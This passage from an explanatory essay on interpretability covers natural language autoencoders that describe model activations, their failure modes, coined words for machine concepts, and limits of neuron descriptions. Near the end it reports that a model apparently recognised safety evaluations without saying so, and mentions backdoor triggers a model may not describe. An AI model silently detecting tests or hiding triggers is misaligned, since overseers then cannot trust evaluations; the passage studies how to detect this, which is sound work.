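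Deleting a claim and measuring the effect on the reconstruction is also an unreliable test of whether the claim is true. On average, deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the test weak for any single claim. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), which audited 1,517 claims from a released autoencoder, describes cases in which the reconstruction depends on a claim's wording even though the claim is false.

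The verbalizer can also get no reward for a true and useful statement. In Lek and colleagues' example, an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right, always with length 1. Without further information, the best guess has an average squared error of 2. If the verbalizer correctly writes that the direction is horizontal, guessing "right" gives an error of 0 half the time and 4 the other half. The average is still 2, so the reward doesn't increase. To fix this, Lek and colleagues also give the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation, so that ruling out two directions helps. On three models, this kept much of the gain in usefulness and limited the growth of false claims.

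These texts can still reveal things that are hard to learn by asking the model. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Qwen3-8B had to guess the native language of people who had written essays in English. With almost every wording of the question, it guessed better from the verbalizer's texts than from the essays themselves. But a text can identify what an activation contains without explaining how the model computed it or will use it, a distinction drawn in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026). Fraser-Taliente and colleagues agree that their method currently gives no insight into the algorithms a model implements.

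### New words for unfamiliar concepts

All these systems describe activations in existing human words. OpenAI notes that some neurons may represent concepts people have no word for. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that this is the normal case, because machines and people divide up the world differently, so even a familiar word is misleading. For example, researchers found a "sentiment neuron" whose activation tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would give its concept a new name, such as "sentiment" with a subscript M for machine, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out.

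Hewitt and colleagues grant that a long enough description in existing words may be sufficient, but they compare this to having to describe a house every time instead of using the word. A word is short, and people can combine it with others, as in "houseboat". It also has to be general enough to be useful in many situations but specific enough to be informative, which rules out both a record of every activation and a vague summary.

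They tried the idea on Gemma, a family of language models from Google. They added a new token to the vocabulary and trained only the list of numbers that represents it, so the model behaves exactly as before when the word is absent. One new word was supposed to mean "good" by Gemma's own standards, so they had Gemma score its own answers and trained the word on pairs of high- and low-scoring ones. Gemma wrote an effusive tiramisu recipe when asked for an "extremely good" one in this sense, but refused when asked for an "extremely not good" one. Refusals were often among the answers it scored lowest. Over 50 samples of each kind, the "extremely good" answers averaged 3.8 out of 5 and the "extremely not good" answers averaged 3.2.

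This is a modest difference, and the experiment shows mainly that Gemma can use the word. For a person, the definition is a list of numbers, as unreadable as any other part of θ. People have to learn what the word means from examples, and it helps only if they can. Hewitt and colleagues accept this and say that the learner must be able to grasp the concept. Their best evidence that people can learn such concepts is that researchers extracted unfamiliar ones from AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, and taught them to four grandmasters. But each of the four had won a world championship title, so the result doesn't show that ordinary players could learn the concepts, or that the same would work in areas without such experts.

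Even a word that people have learned has no fixed rules of inference. Adding a subscript to the label "sentiment" prevents some false conclusions about the concept it names, but readers can't infer anything true from the label until someone finds out how the concept behaves.

### From single neurons to the whole model

Suppose every neuron had a true sentence. It would still be hard to derive a general statement S about the model. The absolute-value network has two units, for which good explanations would be:

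- "positive numbers, more strongly for larger ones"
- "negative numbers, more strongly for those further below zero"

Both sentences describe when each unit is active but leave out how the unit affects the output, so we can't infer from them whether an input and its negative give the same output. Both are true of the network with weights (1, −1, 1, 1), for which the two outputs are always the same. They are also true of the network with weights (1, −1, 1, −1), which returns its input unchanged, so the two outputs differ for any nonzero input.

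S doesn't follow even if we add that both units raise the output. With the weights (2, −1, 1, 1), all the sentences are still true, but an input of 3 gives 6 and an input of −3 gives 3. Deriving S requires knowing exactly how strongly each unit responds and how much it adds to the output, and a description that includes those amounts is a formula.

Claims that a model ignores something are even harder to support. If a topic appeared in none of the 307,200 sentences, that would prove little, because even the best-scoring sentences in Huang and colleagues' test missed half of the strings that activated the neurons they described. An exact weather formula that omits population, by contrast, does show that population isn't used. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise a related worry about backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour. If a model can't describe its own trigger,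 a verbalizer built from that model might miss it too.

English descriptions are more useful for suggesting general claims to check in other ways. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The verbalizer's texts mentioned that language well before the answer began, as if the model had taken the user for a native speaker. This led the team to look for faulty training data, and they found prompts translated into English but paired with answers in the original language.

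One can also count how often a theme occurs across many texts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this to find out whether Opus 4.6 recognises safety tests and other evaluations without saying so. They sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if the verbalizer's text for at least one token indicated a test. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never voiced suspicion. They also flagged two of 50 transcripts of ordinary programming work, both about designing evaluations. When they rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same in each. This is decent evidence that the model recognises some tests, but the team warns against treating the rates as probabilities, since the choice of 50 tokens was arbitrary.
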